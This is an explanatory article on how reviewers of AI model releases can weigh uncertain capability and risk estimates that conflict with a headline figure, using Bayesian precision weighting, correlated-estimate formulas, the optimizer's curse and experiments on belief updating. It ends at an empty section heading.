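# How Decision-Makers Respond When Uncertain Estimates of AI Capability or Risk Conflict with a Headline Figure

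## What does it mean for a range of estimates to conflict with a headline figure?

A headline figure is the first published or most repeated number or one-line verdict about an uncertain quantity. In AI safety, it might be the share of dangerous tasks that a model completes in a test, or the factor by which AI has sped up a company's research. It might also be a phrase such as "very low alignment risk", the verdict that the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5 in the *System Card* (2026) for another of its models, Claude Opus 5. A reviewer who advises on a model's release usually has such a figure before anything more detailed arrives. When a new estimate comes as a range that seems to conflict with the figure, the reviewer has to work out whether the two really conflict, how far to revise their view, and whether the revision changes what the company should do.

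Flood forecasters, intelligence analysts and spaceflight engineers have all faced the same problem. Most controlled experiments on it have studied policymakers, forecast users and the general public, and very few have studied people who review AI models.

People who repeat a finding tend to leave out its range. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates behind "twice" ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

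### Points, ranges and distributions

A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess for an unknown quantity. A distributional estimate assigns a likelihood to each possible value. People usually summarize it by its centre and width. The most common measure of width is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the mean. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

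A confidence interval starts from the data alone. Suppose a model solves 10 of 40 tasks, a score of 25%. The Wilson method, the source of the error bars in *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, needs only the share correct p, the number of tasks n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√[(p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n]) / (1 + z²/n)

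If a model solves 10 tasks out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 14% to 40%. If it solves 100 out of 400, the same score, the interval is 21% to 29%. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true success rate. Strictly, it does not mean that this one interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

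That conclusion requires a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and someone's prior beliefs. Statisticians call what someone believes before seeing the data the prior, and what they believe afterward the posterior. Someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would, after 10 successes in 40, hold a 95% credible interval of about 14% to 40%, almost the same as Wilson's. Someone who had watched a dozen similar models score under 10% would end up with a lower interval from the same data. The distinction rarely matters with plenty of data, but it can matter a good deal with only a handful of survey replies.

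Published ranges are sometimes neither of these. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, for example, reflects different ways of analysing the benchmarks. A range like that shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, and it need not contain the true value with any particular probability.

Other ranges describe the spread of individual cases, which readers can easily mistake for uncertainty about the average. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed data on a language model that ranked the résumés of equally qualified white and Black men. They divided the selection rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one. A customary rule counts a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory. The ratio ran from 0.042 to 1.0 across hiring scenarios, while the 95% confidence interval for its average ran from 0.759 to 0.768.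 A reader who saw only one of these ranges could misjudge either how much the researchers knew or how consistently the model behaved. This is why, under the author checklist of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should make clear whether an error bar shows the standard deviation (the spread of cases) or the standard error (the uncertainty of the mean).

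The centre of a distribution can be ambiguous too. Suppose five researchers estimate how much faster AI makes their work, and answer 1.2, 1.2, 1.5, 2.1 and 6 times. The most common answer is 1.2. The median, with as many answers above it as below, is 1.5. The mean is 2.4, but would be 1.5 without the 6. These three measures are equal in a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but differ in a skewed one, which has a long tail on one side. Estimates of AI speed-ups usually have a long upper tail. If a policy required action at "twice as fast", the mean of these five answers would meet that threshold but the median would not.

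### Four kinds of conflict

Often the headline figure lies inside the new range, and the conflict is only over how confident anyone should be in it. One example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on capability and safety tests published with the model in February 2026. The model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software tasks over ten trials, so it was rated "below" the threshold of 22.5. That is correct for those 45 tasks. If they are treated as a sample of hard software work in general, the Wilson formula gives a range of roughly 33% to 61% (treating each task as a single pass or fail, which somewhat overstates the width), with the 50% threshold near the middle. The best estimate is still 47%, but the result is only weak evidence that the model would score below the threshold on such work in general.

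A wider distribution can raise or lower the estimated chance of harm, depending on which side of the threshold its mean falls. Wilson and colleagues compare two distributions with the same mean of 0.85, on the safe side of the 0.8 threshold, and the chance of a harmful outcome is over 60% greater in the wider one. When the mean is 0.75, on the harmful side, widening the distribution makes harm less likely. A reviewer therefore needs to know the width of the distributions behind both the headline figure and the new estimate, but the headline figure's is often unpublished. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of results on fairness in hiring tools, and 21 gave only point estimates.

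Two figures can also share a name while measuring different things. By the account in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In April 2026 the company had also put AI's effect on its overall pace of progress "well short" of a doubling. Kwa (2026), in a METR note with which some colleagues disagreed, worked out how both could be true:

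- Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model (a Cobb–Douglas production function, which multiplies inputs together after raising each to a power), eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output per person.
- Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not multiply. On a formula that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, company-wide speed grows as output per person to the power 0.55, and 2.8^0.55 is about 1.8.

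So 8, 2.8 and 1.8 could all describe the same company in the same quarter. The exponents are rough, and Kwa acknowledges that wordier code might lower the 2.8 to about 2. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But regardless of the exponents, a reviewer who compared the 8 with a threshold of 2 for company-wide progress would be comparing different quantities.

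Survey estimates can also differ because they measure different things. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, the median reported gain in speed was 3x, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard much faster with AI but gain little value if the dashboard wasn't important. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore calls for surveys of employees who understand exactly what each notion of "uplift" means.

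A test score can be used to estimate two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every score is an inference from some theory of what capability is. One model in their experiments had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's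 questions were easier. Their proposed checklist for evaluators is also a reasonable starting point for a reader with two conflicting numbers. It begins with what a higher score is supposed to mean, then covers which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over and which were held fixed.

A third possibility is that the two figures summarize the same data differently. Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, and the answers ran from 30% to 700%. The median was 100% and the mean 152%, so one colleague could report "twice as productive" and another "two and a half times". If all sixteen answered, removing a single reply of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. Best and typical results can also differ. Anthropic ran each automated test of AI research skill 30 times and in most cases reported the maximum. On the medium version of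 a forecasting problem, the model beat the human baseline in one trial, so it is fair to say both that it can do this and that it usually fails. The choice of cut-off matters too. In the same résumé data, harm occurs in 55% of scenarios if the cut-off is 0.8 and in 21% if it is 0.666. The remedy in each case is to ask for the full distribution or, failing that, to ask which summary and cut-off were used.

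Any conflict that remains after those checks is a real disagreement about the same quantity. In an early-2025 METR experiment, software developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Both figures concern the time the same people spent on the same work, so they cannot both be right, however the data are summarized.

Two estimates of the same quantity can differ by chance, so whether they conflict depends on how large the gap is relative to their uncertainty. For independent estimates, the usual test divides the gap by the combined standard error, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the individual standard errors. A ratio above about 2 is usually treated as a conflict. For example, estimates of 25% and 40% are 15 points apart. If their standard errors are 3 and 4 points, the combined error is 5 points and the ratio is 3, so chance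 is a poor explanation for the gap. If their standard errors are 9 and 12 points, the combined error is 15 points and the ratio is 1, so the same gap is unremarkable.

Estimates can also seem to conflict because people understood the question differently. Five of sixteen Anthropic staff at first answered that Claude Opus 4.6 already could, or within three months probably could, replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic followed up with all five. Some had had an easier or different standard in mind, others became more pessimistic on reflection, and the final count was zero. Anthropic was right to follow up, but it describes no similar check with the eleven who had said no, and rechecking only the "yes" answers could lower the count but not raise it.

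### Who has to decide

A deployment reviewer is anyone who decides, or helps decide, whether a company releases or uses a model and with what safeguards. Companies rarely leave this to one person. For Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities, a separate stress-testing team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. The decision depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's safety policy requires some action. Some of Anthropic's tests have two thresholds. On a set of virology tasks, a score under 50% rules out a dangerous capability, a score over 80% rules it in, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task, and Anthropic sensibly treated it as having reached the upper threshold.

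Outside evaluators such as METR test models or review a company's reasoning, and publish their findings. They can agree with a company about the level of risk and still dispute its verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Government officials set rules, buy AI systems and do some testing of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week probing Claude Opus 4.6 for help with biological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration runs the nuclear tests on Anthropic's models and shares only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company's reviewers have little chance to examine the spread behind those metrics.

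### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a dangerous-capability test, a set of tasks that would help someone do serious harm, and its model completes 20% of them. This is the headline figure that everyone is quoting by the time of the release meeting. Under the company's policy, a model at or above the capability threshold of 30% needs stronger safeguards before release. A second team then estimates the same quantity, the share of such tasks that the model can complete with good tools and prompts. Its estimate is a normal distribution centred on 32% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about 95% of the probability lies between 16% and 48%.

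The distribution is symmetric, so its mean, median and most likely value are all 32%, and the choice among them cannot explain the gap. The headline figure of 20% and the threshold both lie inside the range, one and a half standard deviations and a quarter of a standard deviation below the centre, respectively. Even if the 20% were exact, a gap of 12 points would be too small to establish that the two teams disagree. The reviewer has not been told how precise the 20% is, and how far to revise the estimate depends on that. Whether to require the safeguards depends both on that precision and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

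## How far should a reviewer move when the two disagree?

If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, it follows from probability theory that the reviewer should average the estimates, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. An estimate with half the standard deviation of the other gets four times the weight.

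Suppose the headline figure is m₀ with standard deviation s₀, and the new estimate is m₁ with standard deviation s₁. After seeing both, the reviewer's best estimate is

m₀ + k(m₁ − m₀), where k = s₀² / (s₀² + s₁²)

and its variance is s₀²s₁² / (s₀² + s₁²). The number k is the share of the gap that the reviewer should cross. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, used this rule as the standard for judging how officials and researchers revised their views of development programmes. Their term for giving the width of a range less weight than the rule requires is variance neglect. A reviewer who knows something beyond the headline figure, such as how similar models performed, can add that to the average as a third estimate with its own precision.

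### How precise is the headline figure?

In the invented example, the headline figure is 20% and the second team's estimate is 32% with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the first team used 100 tasks, chance in which tasks it picked gives the headline figure a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points. Then k is 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2, so the reviewer should move a fifth of the way to the second estimate, to 22.4%. This revised estimate has a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

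But the 4 points cover only the error from the choice of tasks. The first team's prompts and tools may also have failed to bring out what the model can do. If errors of that kind have a standard deviation of about 9.2 points, the headline figure's total standard deviation is √(4² + 9.2²), or about 10 points. The reviewer should then move three fifths of the way, to 27.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

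| Headline's standard deviation | Share of the gap to cross | New best estimate | New standard deviation | Chance that the true share is 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.20 | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 2% |
| 8 points | 0.50 | 26.0% | 5.7 points | 24% |
| 10 points | 0.61 | 27.3% | 6.2 points | 33% |
| 18 points | 0.84 | 30.0% | 7.3 points | 50% |

The two published numbers are the same in every row, but the right response depends on the headline figure's uncertainty, which the first team did not state. The reviewer should ask for that first. If the team can't supply it, the reviewer can at least calculate how uncertain the headline would have to be for the best estimate to reach the company's 30% threshold. Its standard deviation would have to be about 18 points.

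Poor elicitation also tends to lower scores, because a badly prompted model usually looks less capable than it is. A reviewer who thinks this lowered the score by about 5 points should start from 25% instead of 20%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate is then 29.3%.

The formula always gives a smaller standard deviation than either estimate had alone. This is reasonable when the estimates agree to within their errors, but it can badly mislead when they don't. Suppose the second team had reported 44% with a standard deviation of 3 points, against a headline of 20% with a standard deviation of 4. The gap is 4.8 times the combined standard error. The formula gives 35.4% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, even though both teams' results make a value near 35.4% very unlikely. *Practical Statistics* (2017), a text for physicists, jokes that combining such discrepant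 measurements is a crime, and suggests that someone probably turned off the detector between the two runs. A reviewer should look for the fault before averaging the estimates.

### Estimates that share data or methods

Two teams at the same company may well use the same tasks, the same scoring software or the same prompts. Their errors are then correlated, and the reviewer needs a formula that includes the correlation ρ. Physicists call the result the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE. If the more precise estimate has standard deviation a and the less precise one has standard deviation b, the weight on the less precise one is

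(a² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

and the variance of the combined estimate is a²b²(1 − ρ²) / (a² + b² − 2ρab).

In the version of the example where the headline's standard deviation is 10 points, a correlation of 0.5 gives a best estimate of 28.6% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. A reviewer who assumed independence would have been too certain, reporting 27.3% with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

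If the headline's standard deviation is 4 points, the same correlation of 0.5 reduces the weight on the second team's estimate to zero. The second team's result then contains all of the first team's error plus some noise of its own, so it adds no information. The reviewer should stay at 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

*On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) shows that at still higher correlations, once ρ exceeds a/b, the less precise estimate gets a negative weight and the combined value lies outside the interval between the two estimates. At a correlation of 0.7, a reviewer who sees the second team's 32% should go down from 20% to 17.8%. The noisier estimate is more exposed to the shared error, so a high value from it suggests that the shared error pushed both results up. This adjustment is correct if the reviewer knows the correlation, but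 usually they are guessing, and *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that a wrong guess in this range risks understating the uncertainty. Most release committees would be wrong to trust such a number when the correlation is a guess, as would I, and it is safer to ignore the noisier estimate.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If n estimates are equally precise and every pair has correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent estimates is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never make them worth more than two. A reviewer who wants more certainty will usually gain more from one evaluator with different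 tasks and methods than from several more who run the same benchmark.

### Estimates picked for being extreme

The reviewer also needs to know why this particular estimate reached them. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen one will on average be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. *Optimizer's curse*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) changed some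 of the paper's figures but not this pattern.

Risk estimates can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the second team ran ten independent analyses, each with a standard deviation of 8 points, and passed on only the highest. If the true share is 20%, the highest of the ten will average about 32%. The second team's result would then be no evidence against the headline figure. The reviewer can fix this by asking for all ten analyses, whose average would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. If a company instead published the lowest of several analyses as its headline, the reviewer would have to correct that figure upwards.

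The correction is different when someone has picked the highest of several estimates of different things. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in twenty areas of dangerous capability, and a colleague brings the highest score, 40%, to the release meeting. The average across areas is 20%, the model's true abilities have a standard deviation of 6 points across areas, and each test has a standard error of 8 points. Here k is 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36, so the best estimate for the top-scoring area is 20 + 0.36 × 20, or about 27%.

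Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this sort, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the evaluator shrinks all twenty scores this way, the highest is no longer too high on average. The evaluator can estimate the average and spread of true abilities from the same twenty scores. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used it.

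How much to shrink depends on the test's error. With an error of 2 points instead of 8, the same 40% would shrink only to 38%. The normal formula also assumes that abilities don't vary too wildly. If a model can be far better in one area than in all the others, the formula will pull a real outlier back too far, which is a serious mistake when the outlier is a dangerous capability.

### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

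So far the calculations have assumed that the analysis behind each estimate is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they really give its probability on the condition that their argument holds. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

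Suppose experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. Even if the experts had called the catastrophe impossible, the risk would still be one in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

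Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying three probabilities: that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. For an AI test, the theory might be that the tasks measure the dangerous ability at all, the model might be the statistical method, and the calculations would include the scoring code. If the three probabilities are 99%, 95% and 99%, the chance of at least one flaw is about 7%.

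This correction matters most when the stated probability is very low. In the version of the example where the headline's standard deviation is 4 points, the reviewer calculated a 2% chance that the true share is 30% or more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole analysis is flawed, and that the reviewer would raise the 2% estimate to 40% if it were. The overall probability then roughly triples, to 5.5%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it rises only from 33% to 34%.

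Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an argument can mean the true risk is lower than stated, but if the stated risk is one in a billion, nearly any alternative is higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument should lower a probability that is close to certainty. They also argue that a risk can still count as small, even though any argument might be flawed, if independent arguments support it. If two independent arguments both support the one in a billion figure, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, both fail together only one time in a million. The total risk is then about two in a billion. This calculation doesn't apply to two safety arguments that rely on the same test results, because they aren't independent.

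The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody can estimate well. If it is one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example rises to one in ten thousand. A reviewer can therefore use the method to reject a stated risk of one in a billion as too low, but not to get a reliable replacement.

### Sources of unknown reliability

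Often the reviewer doesn't know how competent the second team is, so its result is evidence about the team as well as about the model. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who says Elvis Presley is outside. A sensible listener still believes he isn't, and trusts the friend a bit less.

In most of their simulations, someone is 80% confident of a claim and thinks there is a 50% chance that a source is reliable. Reliable sources report the truth 75% of the time, and unreliable ones 50% of the time. If the source contradicts the claim, Bayes' theorem lowers confidence in the claim to 71% and trust in the source to 41%. If the source supports the claim, confidence rises to 87% and trust to 57%.

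The same reasoning applies to ranges. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the second team did its work properly, in which case its estimate has a standard deviation of 8 points, and a 20% chance that it did the work badly, in which case the standard deviation is 30 points. The table gives the reviewer's trust and best estimate after each of two possible results.

| Headline's standard deviation | Second team's result | Chance that the team did its work properly | New best estimate |
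|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 32% | 86% | 22.1% |
| 4 points | 45% | 28% | 21.7% |
| 10 points | 32% | 87% | 26.5% |
| 10 points | 45% | 67% | 31.0% |

If the headline figure is precise, a result of 45% should move the reviewer slightly *less* than a result of 32%, because the 45% result is much more likely to be a mistake. But if the headline figure is imprecise, 45% is less surprising, and it moves the best estimate past the threshold. So the reviewer is justified in distrusting a surprising result only as far as the headline figure deserves confidence. A reviewer who mistakes an imprecise headline figure for a precise one will dismiss results from competent teams and feel justified in doing so.

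### When it is rational to resist

Psychologists have often treated people who find fault with unwelcome evidence as biased. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) tested for this tendency in scientists with strong views about extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Those who replied rated an invented telepathy experiment whose quality and result Koehler had varied. Both groups gave better ratings to studies that agreed with their views. The sceptics did so somewhat more, though the difference was only marginally significant. Because these scientists were judging work close to their own concerns, they resemble AI reviewers more than the students in most such experiments do.

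Koehler also argued that the behaviour could be rational. In his Bayesian model, as Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, people have beliefs about both the question and the reliability of sources, so a result that seems unlikely to be true gives them reason to doubt the study. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, applied the same logic to news. Rational readers rate an outlet more highly when its reports match their expectations, which gives outlets a reason to slant their reports towards those expectations. An evaluator who wants a company's trust is similarly tempted to report something close to the headline figure. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the slant is less severe when readers also receive independent evidence of the truth.

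Two rational people can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) demonstrates this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't, and both groups became more convinced of their original view.

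Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter, Alice, who is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. She assumes that 90% of studies will be correct if the experts are right, but that if the experts are wrong, their biases will make studies no better than a coin toss. Conflicting studies are therefore more likely if the experts are wrong, and Alice thinks that if they are wrong, the death penalty probably works. Seeing conflicting studies raises her confidence from 80% to 88%. The confidence of Bob, an opponent with the opposite beliefs, falls from 20% to 12%.

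Two people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence only if a third factor, such as expert opinion, affects what the evidence means. If they agree on how likely each result would be under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction. A reviewer who becomes more confident in the headline figure after seeing a higher estimate should therefore be able to name the factor that makes the higher estimate count in the headline's favour, and give a reason to believe in it.

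Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 experiment can't rule out that its participants reasoned like Alice and Bob. In the kinds of model where rational divergence is possible, it occurred in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials when they set the probabilities at random. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that different initial levels of trust in a source can also make people's beliefs diverge, even if their views on the question don't affect how they process the evidence.

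It is still a mistake to use the same evidence twice. In the example with a precise headline figure, a result of 45% lowers the chance that the second team did its work properly from 80% to 28%, and the best estimate of 21.7% already takes account of that. If the reviewer now starts from 28% and weighs the same 45% again, that chance falls to 4% and the best estimate to 20.6%, although the reviewer has learned nothing new. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. People use an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then use that judgement to decide how much weight the same statements deserve. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who had made a similar point about their students, saw nothing wrong with judging new evidence in the light of past knowledge. The students' error was to treat evidence already judged in that way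 as further support for their original belief.

The mistake is easy to make over a long period, because people forget why they trust a source. Pilgrim and colleagues model someone who remembers how much they believe a claim and how much they trust its source, but forgets that each belief rests partly on the other. If this person starts with no opinion on either and the source supports the claim five times in a row, their confidence in the claim reaches 94%, when it should be 89%. A reviewer makes the same mistake by trusting an evaluator because its past results matched the headline figure, and trusting the headline figure because the evaluator kept confirming it.

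If the reviewer finds a new reason to distrust the second team, such as a bug in its scoring code, that is separate evidence and can justify lowering the team's weight further.

A reviewer can also apply a test before the new estimate arrives. Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian theory requires a person's current opinion to equal their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Someone who can already predict that the next evaluation will leave them more confident in the headline figure, whatever it finds, should either be more confident now or admit that they won't weigh it fairly. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable shifts of opinion can sometimes be rational, but a reviewer who uses standard Bayesian reasoning to justify resisting the new estimate has to accept this test too.

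## Do people take account of how wide a range is?

People usually respond to the width of a range, but less than Bayesian updating requires. Suppose the headline figure in the invented example is 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the second team reports 32%. The reviewer should move to 22.4% if the second team's standard deviation is 8 points, and to 29.6% if it is 2 points. A reviewer who went halfway in both cases, an extreme form of variance neglect, would end up at 26%, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

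### The development bank experiment

Vivalt and Coville tested for variance neglect among government officials, staff of aid organisations ("practitioners") and researchers. They recruited most of the officials at week-long workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where officials and researchers plan studies of development programmes. According to the paper's text, 162 of 526 eligible attendees (31%) completed the survey, though its table of workshops lists 180 of 552. Participation was limited mainly because interviewers could work only during breaks. Other people took part by video call or near the cafeterias at the two banks' headquarters. In total, 400 people took part, about a fifth of them officials, and 378 gave usable answers.

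In an experiment by Vivalt and Coville, interviewers told respondents that 90% of children were enrolled in school and asked how many percentage points a hypothetical programme would add. Respondents used sliders to spread probability over the possible answers, which gave a full prior distribution. They then saw bar charts of two imagined studies of the same programme and set the sliders again. Vivalt and Coville randomised whether the studies' results were on average better or worse than the respondent had expected, and whether the charts showed no confidence intervals, intervals of ±2 points or ±3 points.

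The two sets of sliders show what share of the gap between prior and new data each person crossed, and the prior and the intervals show what share a Bayesian would have crossed. Vivalt and Coville ran three tests for variance neglect, and one gave a statistically significant result. It covered people who moved towards the new data without overshooting it. Relative to a Bayesian, those who saw wide intervals crossed about 12 percentage points more of the gap than those who saw narrow ones. When the analysis allowed some overshooting and some movement in the wrong direction, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer significant. The answers were noisy, with only 55% falling between staying put and moving all the way.

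The evidence on good news was stronger. The odds of crossing more than half the gap were about twice as high when the studies' results were better than expected. The median respondent behaved as if each result were 0.23 points higher than it was.

To measure how people treated the intervals, Vivalt and Coville added a term λ to the Bayesian formula:

k = s₀² / (s₀² + s₁² + λ)

A negative λ means that the person treats the new result as more precise than its interval implies, and the median λ was −0.99. Vivalt and Coville then simulated how a typical respondent with both biases would react to six new studies. This person would expect an effect of 4.5 points where a Bayesian would expect 4.1, a difference of almost 10%. Their 95% credible interval would be 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the Bayesian's 3.2. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on these numbers because they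 depend on the priors and studies assumed in the simulation.

A negative λ is also not quite the same as neglecting width. With a prior variance of 1.4, the value in the simulation, a Bayesian who saw one study would move 58% of the way to its estimate if its 95% interval were ±2 points, and 38% if it were ±3. Someone with a λ of −0.99 would move 97% and 51% of the way. That person would trust the study too much in both cases, but the interval's width would affect them more than it would a Bayesian. So the experiment gives better evidence that people put too much weight on new studies, and became too certain, than that they ignored differences in width.

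Policymakers, practitioners and researchers showed no significant difference in either bias, but the sample included so few policymakers that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did, and with more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes.

In another part of the survey, 308 people saw real study results and divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out. When the intervals for cash transfers were ±5 points instead of ±2, people gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. They noticed the width, but when a program's estimate was higher, they gave it about as much extra money whether its interval was wide or narrow. A release committee could easily do the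 same, asking for more tests because a range is wide while still treating its midpoint as precise.

### Evidence from other experiments

A more tightly controlled experiment found the pattern more clearly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing a single clue. There were 16 strengths of clue, and a clue that was right with probability p should have moved people from 50% to p. If S is the strength of the clue in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), people on average behaved as if it were

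0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, a clue that should raise someone's confidence to 90% raises it only to about 83%, while one that should raise it to 55% raises it to about 56.5%. People treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at clues that should have raised their confidence to 64%. Most earlier experiments had used stronger clues than that, which helps explain why psychologists long thought that people simply underreact to evidence.

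Augenblick and colleagues found similar behaviour in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little when the outcome was close and news was strong. This suggests that real money and experience don't remove the error. In the experiment, though, errors shrank with practice and were smaller among people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking.

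People can also overlook very large differences in sample size. In *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) gave online workers either a survey of 158 people in the tech industry or data on 750,000 residents of assisted living centres. They measured each worker's beliefs before and after, and calculated how many observations would have led a Bayesian to change their beliefs by the same amount. The median was 41 for the survey and 52 for the data on 750,000 people. The pattern was the same when the researchers swapped the sample sizes between the two topics.

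Officials who choose between programmes also tend to care more about the size of an effect than about how well it was measured. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of invented programmes with randomly assigned features. A large effect, compared with none, made officials 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme. Statistical significance added only 4.2 points, and a sample of 5,000 instead of 20 added 3.2. Officials also rated a study's methods as more credible when it reported a large effect, even though nothing else about it had changed. A reviewer who reacts this way to an alarming test score would overweight it twice, once for its size and again for the quality its size seems to imply. Only 0.7% of the officials invited took part, so the exact figures may not hold for officials in general.

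Other studies of officials are less discouraging. Nakajima (2021) found that US education policymakers preferred larger studies but had no preference for experiments over observational studies. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 policy professionals to choose between programmes whose estimated effects had intervals of either ±1 or ±10 points. Practitioners would accept an effect about 6.2 points smaller to get the narrower interval. The figure for policymakers was 1.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A further analysis suggested that people may have cared mainly about whether the interval excluded zero, rather than how wide it was.

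### Which formats help?

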